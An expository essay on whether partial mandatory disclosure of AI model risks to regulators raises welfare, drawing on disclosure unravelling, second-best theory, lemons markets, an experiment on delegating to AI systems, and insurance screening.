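# Partial mandatory disclosure of AI model risk to regulators and its effects on welfare

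## Private information, partial disclosure and the second best

Partial mandatory disclosure requires a party to report some of what it knows and lets it withhold the rest. Food labels work this way, and so do the tables of patient deaths that New York and Pennsylvania publish for heart surgeons. Companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models know things about the risks of their models that regulators do not, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have more recently passed laws that require these companies to report some of it.

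Economic theory does not guarantee that society is better off with part of the information than with none. It also shows that when a partial disclosure rule does harm, the harm has a specific cause that one can look for.

### What a developer knows and a regulator does not

In economics, *private information* is what one party knows and the other does not. A developer has a good deal of it. Before releasing a model, it usually runs evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network and whether it refuses to. The developer sees the results, and it also sees how the model fails when its own staff use it, sometimes long before any outsider gets access. It knows how well its safeguards (the filters and training that should block harmful use) held up when testers tried to get around them, and how hard it would be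 for a thief to copy the model from its servers.

Developers often do not disclose what they know about training data, safety problems during development and internal test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they publish about their models. It gives them 32% for information about risks, less than for information about capabilities. Companies describe their safeguards in general terms but do not publish tests of whether the safeguards work. For models that a developer uses only in-house, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes reports on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, partly to inform the new laws.

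A law can narrow this gap but will not close it. The *remaining private information*, which is what the regulator still does not know after the developer complies, has three origins.

A developer that never tested its model for a given danger has nothing to report about it, but lawmakers can require the test as well as the report. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes requiring designers of automated decision systems to calculate an error profile, in part because doing so generates new information.

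Other facts exist but fall outside the duty to report. Leaving them out can be justified, because a detailed account of how a model could assist an attack would also help the attacker. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share general insights widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

A regulator may also receive reports that it cannot check. *Verification*, a check of a report by someone other than the party that made it, takes access and skill that the regulator may lack. If it cannot test a claim such as "our safeguards stop most attacks", it learns what the developer is willing to say but not whether the claim is true. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to show their systems in a favourable light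 in model cards, the fact sheets published with a model, and suggests outside audits as a complement.

How to strengthen a disclosure law depends on which of these problems it has. Adding reportable items does not help if nobody has run the tests or if the claims cannot be checked.

### Why developers do not simply volunteer the information

*Welfare*, the standard for judging such a law, is total benefits minus total costs to everyone affected, including third parties such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down with a model's help. A rule can raise welfare and still leave developers worse off, so who gains and who loses is a separate question.

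Developers also differ in a hidden characteristic, their *type*, which in the simplest case is either low-risk or high-risk. A regulator that cannot tell the types apart has to treat them alike, which economists call *pooling*. Suppose it imposes the same waiting period on every new model, chosen to suit an average one. The wait is too long for safe models and too short for dangerous ones, and if it is burdensome enough, the developers of safe models take their business elsewhere. The remaining developers are then riskier than the average for which the regulator chose the wait. This is *adverse selection*, in which terms set for the average attract the worse types and drive out the better ones because the party setting them cannot tell the types apart.

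The safe developers might be able to fix this themselves by publishing their test results. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why they would, and why nearly everyone else would then have to follow. Suppose four developers have models with expected harms of 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the regulator is stricter the more harm it expects. If all four stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 15, so the developer at 0 does better by publishing its results. The average among the remaining three is now 20, so the developer at 10 publishes too. The developer at 20 then does the same, because the regulator would otherwise assume 25. Only the developer at 30 stays silent, and the regulator can infer its harm from that. This process is called *disclosure unravelling*, and if it worked reliably, a disclosure law would be unnecessary.

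However, this result holds only if the evidence can be incomplete but not false, and everyone knows that it exists and costs nothing to show. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, list the obstacles that earlier economists found, and these fit AI developers rather well. The regulator may not know whether a silent developer has any evidence, and then it cannot tell a developer that hid a bad result from one that never ran the test. Disclosure may be costly, for instance because it gives away trade secrets. The audience may also be naive and fail to read silence as bad news.

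Ali and colleagues add another obstacle to full disclosure, which arises when the informed party gains nothing from it. If a buyer proves to a monopolist how much she would pay, the monopolist will charge her exactly that price. In their model, full, partial and no disclosure can all be equilibria. A developer could be in the same position as the buyer if the regulator responded to every admission by tightening its demands until release was barely worthwhile.

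*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of markets for AI systems, describes unravelling as often incomplete in practice and notes that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmark scores while under-reporting safety risks. It draws a parallel with nutrition labelling, where makers of healthy food disclosed voluntarily but makers of unhealthy food often did not, and mandatory labels then improved welfare by making the bad attributes visible. The low transparency score for AI risks fits this pattern, although costly disclosure would also produce a low score.

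There is a reasonable case for mandatory disclosure, because it applies even to developers who benefit from withholding information, though it makes them disclose only the items the mandate lists.

### When part of the information cannot hurt

A partial rule is safe in one setting, where a single decision-maker chooses the best action for welfare given what it knows and everyone else behaves exactly as before.

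David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a decision-maker who acts optimally does at least as well with a more informative source of information, whatever its prior beliefs and whatever is at stake. One source is more informative than another if adding noise to the first would reproduce the second. The result holds because a lone decision-maker can always ignore what it has learned, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) explains. No report is a very noisy version of a report on one hazard, which is in turn a noisy version of a report on two. For a lone decision-maker, partial disclosure is therefore at least as good as silence and no better than full disclosure.

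In a hypothetical example, releasing a model brings society a benefit of 30. The model may carry a cyber hazard, a biological hazard, or both. Each is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and each one present causes harm of 100 if the model is released. The regulator can permit or block the release, and blocking it produces no benefit or harm.

| What the regulator learns | When it permits release | Expected welfare |
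|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 |
| Whether the cyber hazard is present | If the cyber hazard is absent (probability 0.9) | 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 18 |
| Whether each hazard is present | If both are absent (probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) | 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 |

With no information, allowing the release gives higher expected welfare than blocking it. A report on the cyber hazard alone lets the regulator block releases that would cause losses of 100 or more, which raises expected welfare by 8 even though the regulator learns nothing about the biological hazard. Reporting the biological hazard as well adds another 6.3. Total welfare rises at each step, although the developer loses whenever the regulator blocks a release.

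### The theorem of the second best

The best-known warning against partial measures is a theorem about economies that Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. People often take it to show more than it does. An economy is at a *Pareto optimum* when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Reaching one requires a set of conditions to hold together, such as price equal to marginal cost in every market. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that if a constraint prevents one of these conditions from holding, the others, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The *second best* is the best result attainable under that constraint, and reaching it usually requires departing from the other conditions too.

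Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, restates the proof. Society chooses quantities of goods $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ to maximise welfare $F$ within a production limit $G = 0$. Write $F_i$ and $G_i$ for the effect on $F$ and $G$ of a little more of good $i$. At the optimum,

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}$$

for every good $i$: the rate at which people would trade one good for another equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now let something hold good 1 away from its condition, so that $F_1/F_n = k\,G_1/G_n$ with $k$ different from 1. Maximising again under the extra constraint gives

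$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}\cdot\frac{1+\frac{\mu}{\beta G_i}H_i}{1+\frac{\mu}{\beta G_n}H_n}$$

Here $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the weights on the production limit and the new constraint in the solution, and $H_i$ measures how a little more of good $i$ affects the new constraint. Unless the last fraction equals 1, the old condition for good $i$ is no longer the right target. The fraction equals 1 under certain separability conditions, roughly when the goods do not interact in the relevant way, but Wiens regards these conditions as very restrictive for a real economy.

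*A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey 2012) illustrates the size of the effect with a numerical example. In an economy with three equally important goods, the government taxes good Y at 10% and cannot change that. It also taxes good Z. If the tax on Z is up to 9.6%, abolishing it lowers welfare, because the remaining tax on Y then leads people to shift their spending from Y to Z. This contradicts the textbook advice to abolish the tax on Z because doing so removes at least one distortion. If the tax on Z is higher than 9.6%, abolishing it raises welfare.

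In both the example and the general theorem of the second best, a step towards the ideal can make things better or worse. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers who know very little should still apply the textbook rules piece by piece. Lipsey replied that Ng's own premises favour leaving things as they are, and that under more realistic premises there is no general presumption for any policy, including the status quo. The effect of a change depends on the particular case, so each case has to be studied.

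The theorem applies to disclosure only by analogy. Lipsey and Lancaster's proof covers optimisation in general, not just taxes, as Wiens stresses, but reporting a hazard is different from setting a price at its ideal level. The theorem also does not contradict Blackwell. In the two-hazard example, the regulator picks the best action given what it knows and nobody else changes their behaviour, whereas the harm in Lipsey's tax example came from people shifting their spending.

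### An AI rule that backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this kind of response among AI companies. An upstream firm builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use. Each firm can pay to make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the improvement it contributes. A safer product earns more revenue, which the firms split according to a deal they negotiate beforehand. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

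With no regulation, and with the cost and revenue parameters all equal to 1, the firms split the revenue equally. Each contributes 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875. Now the regulator requires the downstream firm alone to reach 0.49. That is below the level the product had already reached, but the upstream firm can now count on its partner to reach 0.49 whatever it contributes itself. If the revenue split stayed equal, then under the model's formulas the upstream firm would contribute nothing and earn 0.245, while the downstream firm would pay for all of the safety and keep almost no profit.

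The firms anticipate this when they bargain. The split that maximises their joint profit now gives the upstream firm about 88% of the revenue, enough to make it contribute 0.245. The downstream firm adds another 0.245, just enough to meet the legal minimum, and makes no profit. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

Requiring 0.5 from the upstream firm and 1 from the downstream firm works much better, raising safety to 1 and each firm's profit to 0.25. Both firms already wanted to promise each other more effort, and the regulation makes that promise binding.

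A fall of one hundredth is tiny, but the result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs and shared revenue, there is always some weak requirement on the downstream firm that lowers safety, though a requirement at or above the unregulated level of safety never does. A more important limitation here is that the model covers safety standards and not disclosure. It also has no third parties whose losses could be counted, so it does not yield a figure for welfare. It does show that a partial rule can reduce safety by changing what an uncovered firm finds profitable.

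### How partial disclosure can do harm

If welfare falls after a disclosure rule, then, one of Blackwell's assumptions must have failed. Either somebody changed their behaviour in response to the rule, or the person deciding did not make the choice that maximises welfare. (The paperwork costs something too, but that is true of any rule.)

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel note that in a game, where players respond to one another, extra information can leave some or even all of them worse off, though zero-sum games are an exception. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) adds that this can happen even when the game has a single equilibrium both before and after the information arrives, so the loss need not come from players settling on the worse of several equilibria. According to *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), the recipient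 of information can also end up worse off by gathering facts before hearing from a better-informed party.

Buyers and developers of AI models could respond in several ways. Buyers who learn one more fact may trade differently, and some worthwhile trades may disappear. Developers may test less if they would have to report a bad result, or pick the tests or figures that make their models look safer. They may also shift risk from hazards the rule measures to hazards it does not, and the two-hazard example shows roughly how large that shift would have to be to do harm.

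Suppose the law covers only the cyber hazard, and the developer moves safety staff from the biological hazard to the cyber hazard. The extra staff achieve nothing, so the probability of the cyber hazard stays at 0.1, while neglect raises the probability of the biological hazard to 0.2. The regulator still permits release when the cyber hazard is absent, because the expected gain is 30 − 20 = 10. Welfare is now 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 10 without the law. The law does net harm only if the probability of the biological hazard rises above about 0.19, nearly double its original level. Even if the extra staff eliminated the cyber hazard, welfare would only return to 10 if the probability of the biological hazard were 0.2.

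Partial disclosure can reduce welfare even if developers do not respond to it, because the regulator may decide badly. Take the same model, and suppose the law requires a report on a minor defect that half of all such models have and that reduces welfare by 2. Without the report, expected welfare is 10 − 1 = 9. A sensible regulator would permit release whether or not the report revealed the defect, so expected welfare would stay at 9. A regulator that fears bad publicity and blocks every model with a known defect would reduce it to 0.5 × 10 = 5. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives the general condition: under a fixed decision rule, better data can hurt only if the expected loss is not a concave function of the decision-maker's beliefs. Less formally, the decision-maker must err at some beliefs, and the new information must move it towards those beliefs.

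An overreaction of this sort would probably also affect how developers behave. Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling warns that, without legal protection, a developer may have strong reasons to suppress what it knows about a danger rather than disclose it before it has a remedy.

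## Markets where buyers learn one more fact about quality

If buyers learn something new about a product because of a disclosure rule, they may pay more or less for it, and a seller who can now get only the lower price may stop selling. If the product was worth more to buyers than it cost to supply, society is worse off without it, even though nobody lied about it. Economists have studied this problem since 1970, mostly with used cars as the example, and a recent experiment applies it to AI systems.

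### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. In his model, one group owns $N$ cars, whose quality $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality $x$ at $x$, while a second group, who have no cars, value it at $1.5x$. Since buyers value every car more than its owner does, ideally every car would be sold.

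Suppose the price is 1. Owners who value their cars at less than 1 offer them for sale, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they value any car on offer at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and refuse to pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, the average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. At any price $p$ up to 2, the average quality on offer is $p/2$, which buyers value at $0.75p$. That is less than $p$, so no car sells at any price.

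This market collapses because owners know more than buyers about the quality of their cars. If owners knew as little as buyers, each would treat his car as an average one, worth 1, and would sell it at any price between 1 and 1.5. If buyers had enough money, all $N$ cars would be sold for a total gain of $N/2$, the same gain as when everyone knows each car's quality. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the losses of cheated buyers and the trade lost when dishonest sellers drive honest ones out of business.

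Partial disclosure can recover much of the gain from trade in Akerlof's model. If an inspector certifies only whether each car's quality is above 1, the market for uncertified cars still collapses. But the certified cars have an average quality of 1.5, so buyers will pay up to 2.25 for one, which is more than even the owner of the best car wants. All the certified cars therefore sell, and the gain from trade is $3N/8$, or three quarters of the maximum.

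If the line is at a quality $t$ of 2/3 or less, the cars between $t$ and $3t$ sell and the total gain is $Nt^2$. A line at 1/3 recovers only 22% of the maximum gain, because the certificate covers so many poor cars that the owners of the best ones won't sell. The best line is at 2/3, where a single yes-or-no fact recovers 89% of it.

The inspector could only help here, because nobody was trading before. But many markets with hidden quality do function, and in those a new fact can disrupt worthwhile trade.

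### Three kinds of seller

A hypothetical market has three equally common kinds of seller, A, B and C. Many identical buyers compete with one another, so the price equals the average value of the goods that trade.

| Seller | Value to buyers | Seller's cost | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 100 | 45 | 55 |

With no disclosure, the price is the average of 10, 40 and 100, which is 50. That covers each seller's cost, so all three sell and the average gain is (10 + 10 + 55) / 3 = 25.

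Suppose buyers learn which goods are C and nothing else. C's price rises to 100. Buyers still cannot tell A from B, so they will pay at most the average value of the two, 25, which is below B's cost of 30. Sellers of B leave the market, the price of the remaining goods drops to 10, and the average gain falls to (10 + 0 + 55) / 3 = 21.7. If buyers learned the quality of every good, B would sell for 40 and the average gain would return to 25.

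If C's cost rises from 45 to 60 and nothing else changes, C will not sell at 50 without disclosure. The average without C is 25, so B will not sell either. Only A sells, and the average gain is 3.3. Telling buyers which goods are C brings C into the market at a price of 100 and raises the average gain to 16.7. Full disclosure also brings in B and raises the average gain to 20.

| What buyers learn | Average gain if C's cost is 45 | Average gain if C's cost is 60 |
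|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 3.3 |
| Which goods are C | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Which goods are A | 25 | 20 |
| The quality of every good | 25 | 20 |

The sign of the rule's effect depends on whether C sells when buyers know nothing. At a cost of 45, C does sell, which keeps the average price high enough for B to sell too. Identifying C lowers the price B can get, so B stops selling, and C makes no sale it wasn't already making. At a cost of 60, neither C nor B sells when buyers know nothing, so B has no sale to lose. The threshold is 50, the price when all three sell. The rule lowers the average gain by 3.3 (a third of B's gain of 10) if C's cost is 50 or less, and raises it if C's cost is between 50 and 100.

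The rule also moves money between sellers. When C's cost is 45, identifying C cuts A's profit from 50 to 10 and B's from 20 to 0, and raises C's from 5 to 55. When C's cost is 60, C's profit rises from 0 to 40 and nobody loses. Buyers break even on average in both cases because they bid the price up to what the goods are worth. C would support the rule in both markets, so support from the best sellers is poor evidence that a disclosure rule is good for society.

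The third row of the table shows that a warning on the worst goods, unlike a certificate for the best, does no harm when C's cost is 45 and achieves as much as full disclosure when it is 60. This holds more generally if every good is worth more than it costs. Taking the worst goods out of the pool raises the average value of the rest, so no other seller has a reason to leave, and the worst goods still sell at their own lower price. But the warning has to cover only one quality. A warning that covered both A and B would give buyers the same information as the certificate for C, so it would also drive B out.

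The example relies on two assumptions that a real market might not meet. One is that the market trades at 50 whenever it can. When C's cost is 45, a price of 10 would also equal the average value of the goods traded, because only A would sell. That price probably would not last, because a buyer who offered 46 would attract all three kinds of goods, worth 50 on average. If the market did stay at 10, though, identifying C would raise the average gain from 3.3 to 21.7.

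The more important assumption for AI is that a sale affects only the buyer and the seller. Suppose C's cost is 45 and each sale of B's product also costs outsiders 15, for instance because criminals misuse it. Each of B's sales then reduces welfare by 5. With no disclosure, average welfare is 20. Identifying C drives B out of the market and raises average welfare to 21.7. Full disclosure to buyers brings B back, and average welfare returns to 20. Losing a trade reduces welfare only if the trade's total benefits exceed its total costs, including those to outsiders, and buyers do not check that before they buy.

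### When better-informed buyers trade less

Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, found that trade improves when buyers learn more about quality, as long as the demand curve slopes downward. He also found that a wider gap in knowledge between sellers and buyers does not always reduce trade. If sellers learn more about their own goods, buyers have more reason to suspect the goods that are for sale and offer less for them, but sellers' willingness to sell may also change, so trade can rise or fall.

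Demand usually slopes downward because extra units go to people who want them less. In the three-seller market, buyers are identical and each additional seller raises average quality, so buyers will pay 10 when only A sells, 25 when A and B sell, and 50 when all three do. Demand therefore slopes upward, so Levin's guarantee does not apply. The guarantee is more likely to hold where buyers differ widely in how much they want the product.

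Levin's buyers learn whether each good is above or below a certain quality. Facts about real products tend to be less clear-cut. For example, a brand may have a larger share of good products than its rival but still sell some bad ones. In the working paper *The Effects of Buyer Information on Consumer and Total Welfare in Competitive Markets*, Roberts (2015) allows for such facts and finds that, unlike in Levin's case, trade can fall even when demand slopes downward.

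His simplest example has nine goods. Four are worth 1 to buyers and cost nothing to supply, three are worth 4 and cost 2, and two are worth 8 and cost 3. The average value is 3.56, which is above the highest cost, so all nine sell for a total gain of 20. Then buyers learn which of two groups each good belongs to. One group contains the four worst goods and one middling good, and the other contains two middling goods and the two best. Buyers will pay only 1.6, the average value, for a good in the worse group. The middling good there costs 2 to supply, so its seller withdraws it, and the total gain falls to 18.

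Roberts also shows that when sellers outnumber buyers, a new fact about quality can increase the number of sales and still lower welfare. Buyers choose the group of goods that offers them the best bargain, but sales from that group may create a smaller combined gain for buyer and seller than sales from another group would. A regulator that judged a disclosure rule by counting sales would therefore sometimes be wrong about its effect on welfare.

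Roberts then replaces the market with a mechanism that assigns the goods and gives everyone a reason to report truthfully. Under such a mechanism, more information never lowers welfare, which is similar to Blackwell's result for a single decision-maker. This suggests that when more information does lower welfare, the cause is how a market with one price per group responds to it.

Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2023) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Optimal information disclosure and market outcomes*. In their model, better information always raises total surplus, the combined gains of buyers and sellers. Good and bad firms have the same costs, and each produces more when its price is higher. If buyers cannot tell the firms apart, all firms get the same price and produce the same amount. When buyers know more, better firms get higher prices and expand while worse ones shrink, so the average quality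 of purchases rises.

The assumption about costs explains the difference from the three-seller market. There, B had higher costs than A and left because their shared price no longer covered B's costs. Whether better quality costs more to supply therefore matters for real products. For AI models it probably does, since safety testing and safeguards take staff and computing power. A developer that had already paid for this work would not withdraw a finished model because of the expense, but might spend less on the next one.

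### Who gets the gains

Hopenhayn and Saeedi find that better information can leave either buyers or sellers worse off, even where it always raises total surplus. In their model, a product that is better by 1 sells for exactly 1 more, so buyers do not benefit directly from higher quality. They benefit only when the general level of prices falls, which depends on how much the firms produce in total.

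Better information spreads prices out, and the effect on total output depends on the shape of the supply curve. For example, two firms might both get a price of 10 until information moves one to 5 and the other to 15. If each firm supplies the square root of its price, total output falls from 6.3 to 6.1, because the firm with the lower price cuts back by more than the other expands, and buyers lose. If each firm supplies the square of its price, output rises from 200 to 250 and buyers gain. The general price level would then adjust, which dampens the change without reversing it. A planner who cares equally about buyers and sellers should disclose everything, but one who cares more about buyers may prefer to leave some quality levels pooled where the supply curve flattens out.

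Information has a still larger effect on the division of the gains when a single seller sets the price. Kartik and Zhong (2025), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, study one seller who names a price and one buyer who accepts or refuses it, where the good is always worth at least as much to the buyer as it costs the seller. Depending on what the two know about the good, their payoffs can be any pair that meets three conditions: the payoffs add up to no more than the total gain from trade, the buyer does not lose on average, and the seller gets at least what she could earn by always charging the lowest value the good might have to the buyer (or zero, if that would lose money).

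The buyer can get the whole gain from trade even though the seller sets the price. Suppose a good is worth either 20 or 100 to the buyer, with equal probability, and always costs the seller 20. Only the seller knows which value it has. In one equilibrium, the seller always charges 20, because the buyer would take any higher price as a sign that the good is worth only 20 and refuse to pay it. The buyer then pays 20 for something worth 60 on average, so he gets the entire average gain of 40.

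If a disclosure rule revealed the value to the buyer, the seller could charge exactly that value, 20 or 100. The good would still always sell and the total gain would still be 40, but the seller would get all of it. If neither knew the value, the seller would charge 60 and again keep the whole gain. The buyer therefore gains nothing when both know the value or when neither does, and he does better when only the seller knows. Kartik and Zhong also prove that a buyer who knows more than the seller, but not everything, can sometimes do better still.

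Policymakers may also care about something other than the total gain, such as getting loans to as many people as possible. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025), a preliminary draft, works out what a policymaker should disclose in a competitive market where better goods cost more to supply. Full disclosure is best for a policymaker who cares only about the total gain. If the policymaker cares about the number of sales, or cares enough about keeping the price high, the best policy is to reveal the very worst goods and mix the other bad ones with good ones.

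The cost of maximising sales follows from their numbers. Out of 100 goods, 75 are worth nothing to buyers and cost 0.125 each to supply, while the other 25 are worth 1 each and cost 0.5 each to supply.

| What buyers learn | Goods sold | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The quality of every good | 25 | 12.5 |
| Which goods belong to a mixed group of 25 good and 25 bad | 50 | 9.4 |

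Buyers will pay 0.5 for a good from the mixed group, which just covers the cost of the good ones. The policy doubles the number of sales but loses a quarter of the gain, because half the goods sold are worthless. It could still be right if each sale benefits third parties enough. Harm to third parties, which some AI models can cause, would instead count against the policy.

Full disclosure also yields at least as much total surplus as any alternative in the three-seller market and in Hopenhayn and Saeedi's model. This does not justify every step towards full disclosure, because disclosing one fact can be worse than disclosing none.

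### An experiment with AI systems

These models assume that buyers draw the right conclusions from whatever they learn. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this when they choose between AI systems.

In an online experiment, 330 participants each made 30 decisions. They classified ten photographs of skin as benign or cancerous, approved or rejected ten loan applications, and judged whether each of ten hotel reviews was fake. In each round, participants could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins and a wrong one earned nothing. Participants learned after each round whether the answer was right, but the pool of systems then changed, so they could not find a good system and keep using it.

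In use, good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15% of the time, because of poor training data. All the good systems and a third of the bad ones had a high accuracy score from testing, while the other bad systems had a low score. Accuracy was therefore a partial disclosure that could mislead only by making a bad system look good.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems in the pool were bad, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. In each case, 50 people saw only the systems' names and another 50 also saw the accuracy scores. As a benchmark, a further 30 people were given a pool with nine bad systems and saw both accuracy and data quality, which identified the good system with certainty.

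Erlei and colleagues expected people to answer about 55% of the questions correctly on their own, which would earn them 16.5 coins per round. They subtracted this amount from the payoff of delegating, because someone who delegates gives it up. A good system earns 27 coins per round on average and a bad one 4.5. When the pool contains three bad systems, eight systems have a high score and seven of those are good, so delegating to one of the eight earns on average 0.875 × 27 + 0.125 × 4.5 − 16.5 = 7.69 coins more than answering alone. The other expected payoffs can be calculated the same way.

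| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.69 | not tested |
| 6 | −3 | 3 | not tested |
| 9 | −9.75 | −6.38 | 10.5 |

Some of these figures differ from those Erlei and colleagues printed. For three bad systems, they give 4.5 and 8.79, and their figures for nine (−8.25, −4.875 and 12) fit a price of 15 coins instead of 16.5. The signs agree, so the predictions stay the same. A participant who maximised expected earnings would always delegate with three bad systems in the pool, with six only after seeing the accuracy scores, and with nine only under full disclosure.

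Participants responded much less to the number of bad systems than this. Averaged over the groups that saw names and those that saw accuracy, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 rounds.

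Showing accuracy had no detectable effect on how often people delegated. It did help them delegate to better systems.

| Bad systems out of ten | What participants saw | Change in odds of picking a bad system | Change in coins per ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | −91% | +36.4 |
| 6 | Accuracy | −60% | +23.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | −55% | +8.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | −99.7% | +91.4 |

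All changes are relative to participants who saw only names. Since a correct answer earned 30 coins, the accuracy scores were worth a little over one extra correct answer in ten when three systems were bad, and a little under one in ten when six were. The scores almost entirely offset the doubling of bad systems from three to six.

These gains are close to what a perfect decision-maker would achieve. Someone who delegated only when it raised their expected earnings would gain about 39 coins per ten rounds from the accuracy scores with three bad systems, 30 with six and nothing with nine. With nine, even most systems with a high score are bad, so the best decision is never to delegate, whatever the score. A partial disclosure can therefore identify many bad products and still be useless if too many others go undetected.

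### Good systems that people did not use

The participants who had full information delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. They knew which system was right 90% of the time, and few people could match that accuracy on their own. By not always delegating, they lost an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of the 810 they could have expected over 30 rounds.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or distrusted AI regardless of the label. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but more disclosure would not have helped in any of these cases, because these participants already had all the relevant information. On average, participants with full information and nine bad systems did only about as well as those who saw accuracy alone and had three bad systems.

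The underuse also means that an estimate of a disclosure law's benefit would be too high if it assumed everyone would switch to the better product. But the stakes in the experiment were a few pence per decision, and a hospital choosing diagnostic software would presumably look at the evidence more carefully than an online volunteer judging hotel reviews.

### What the experiment could not find

Erlei and colleagues conclude that enforceable disclosure rules, even imperfect ones, can bring meaningful welfare gains in real AI markets. Their results partly support this, since people did use an incomplete fact to avoid bad systems. Critics of partial disclosure therefore cannot assume that buyers would ignore such a fact or be badly misled by it.

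However, the experiment could not have detected the damage in the three-seller market, because prices in the experiment were fixed and no seller could leave, enter, improve a product or change what it disclosed. Each participant was in effect Blackwell's lone decision-maker, whom an extra fact cannot harm if he uses it sensibly. The paper acknowledges that it covers only the short run. It also notes that if prices could move, they would fall as bad systems became more common, until the sellers of good systems left. An experiment with human sellers who had different costs and could withdraw would be a much better test of whether partial disclosure drives out the middle of the market.

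The accuracy scores were also truthful, free to produce and as reliable as participants had been told. Real developers choose which benchmarks to report and can train a model to do well on them. If bad developers learned to get high scores, the scores would be less useful. Using the experiment's numbers, with six bad systems, delegating to a high-scoring system stops being worthwhile once about 58% of the bad systems have high scores. In the actual design, a third of them did.

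### When the regulator is the one who learns

The theory and the experiment both concern what buyers know, so their results apply only if the regulator publishes what developers report or uses it to certify products. A report that the regulator keeps private doesn't change buyers' beliefs or prices. Certification could take the form of a label, or of a licence if buyers know that the regulator refuses one to models that fail a test.

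Publication alone may not be enough if nobody can check the individual results. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) shows why with the example of a dealer who has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, all at a fixed price. Buyers will buy a car only if it has at least an even chance of being good. The dealer announces a test that all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones will pass. If buyers believed this, they would buy the 60 cars that passed.

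But suppose buyers can see only how many cars passed. The dealer values a good car more than a bad one if she has to keep it, so she would rather fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The totals would still match what she announced. Buyers can anticipate this swap, so they buy nothing. Lin and Liu prove that the same problem arises when prices can adjust. In their market for lemons, a seller who cannot commit to an honest test cannot credibly disclose anything useful, even though she would make the most money by revealing everything if she could do so credibly.

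An AI developer that publishes only the share of safety tests its models passed may be in a similar position. Buyers would need someone to check which models passed which tests, and a regulator with access to the individual results could do that. Without that access, a certificate from the regulator would add little to the developer's own claims.

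## Insurance and licences for applicants who can prove part of their risk

Customers know more about their own risks than an insurer does, just as car owners know more about their cars than buyers do. Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's model, an insurer can offer a *menu*, a set of terms designed so that each type of customer picks the one meant for it and so reveals its risk. A regulator that licenses AI models could do the same. How much a disclosure rule adds then depends on how well the menu works without it, and on which applicants would reject every option on it.

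### How a menu separates risks

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) worked out the menu of policies that competing insurers offer. Each policy fixes both a price and an amount of cover. High-risk customers buy full cover at a high rate, and low-risk customers buy a little cover at a low rate. High-risk customers don't choose the cheaper policy because it covers so little.

In a hypothetical example, everyone has 100 and might lose 64. The probability of the loss is 0.5 for high-risk customers and 0.25 for low-risk ones, and the two groups are the same size. Everyone values wealth at its square root, which makes them dislike risk. An uninsured low-risk customer values 100 at 10 and the 36 left after a loss at 6, for an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. This is the value of a guaranteed 81. Full cover at a fair premium, equal to the expected loss, would cost this customer 16 and leave a guaranteed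 84.

The insurer can't offer the low-risk customer full cover at the low rate, because high-risk customers, whose fair premium is 32, would buy it too. To deter them, it has to limit cover at that rate to about 10.5. The low-risk customer is then as well off as if he had 82 for certain, so he gets only about a third of the benefit that full cover would give him.

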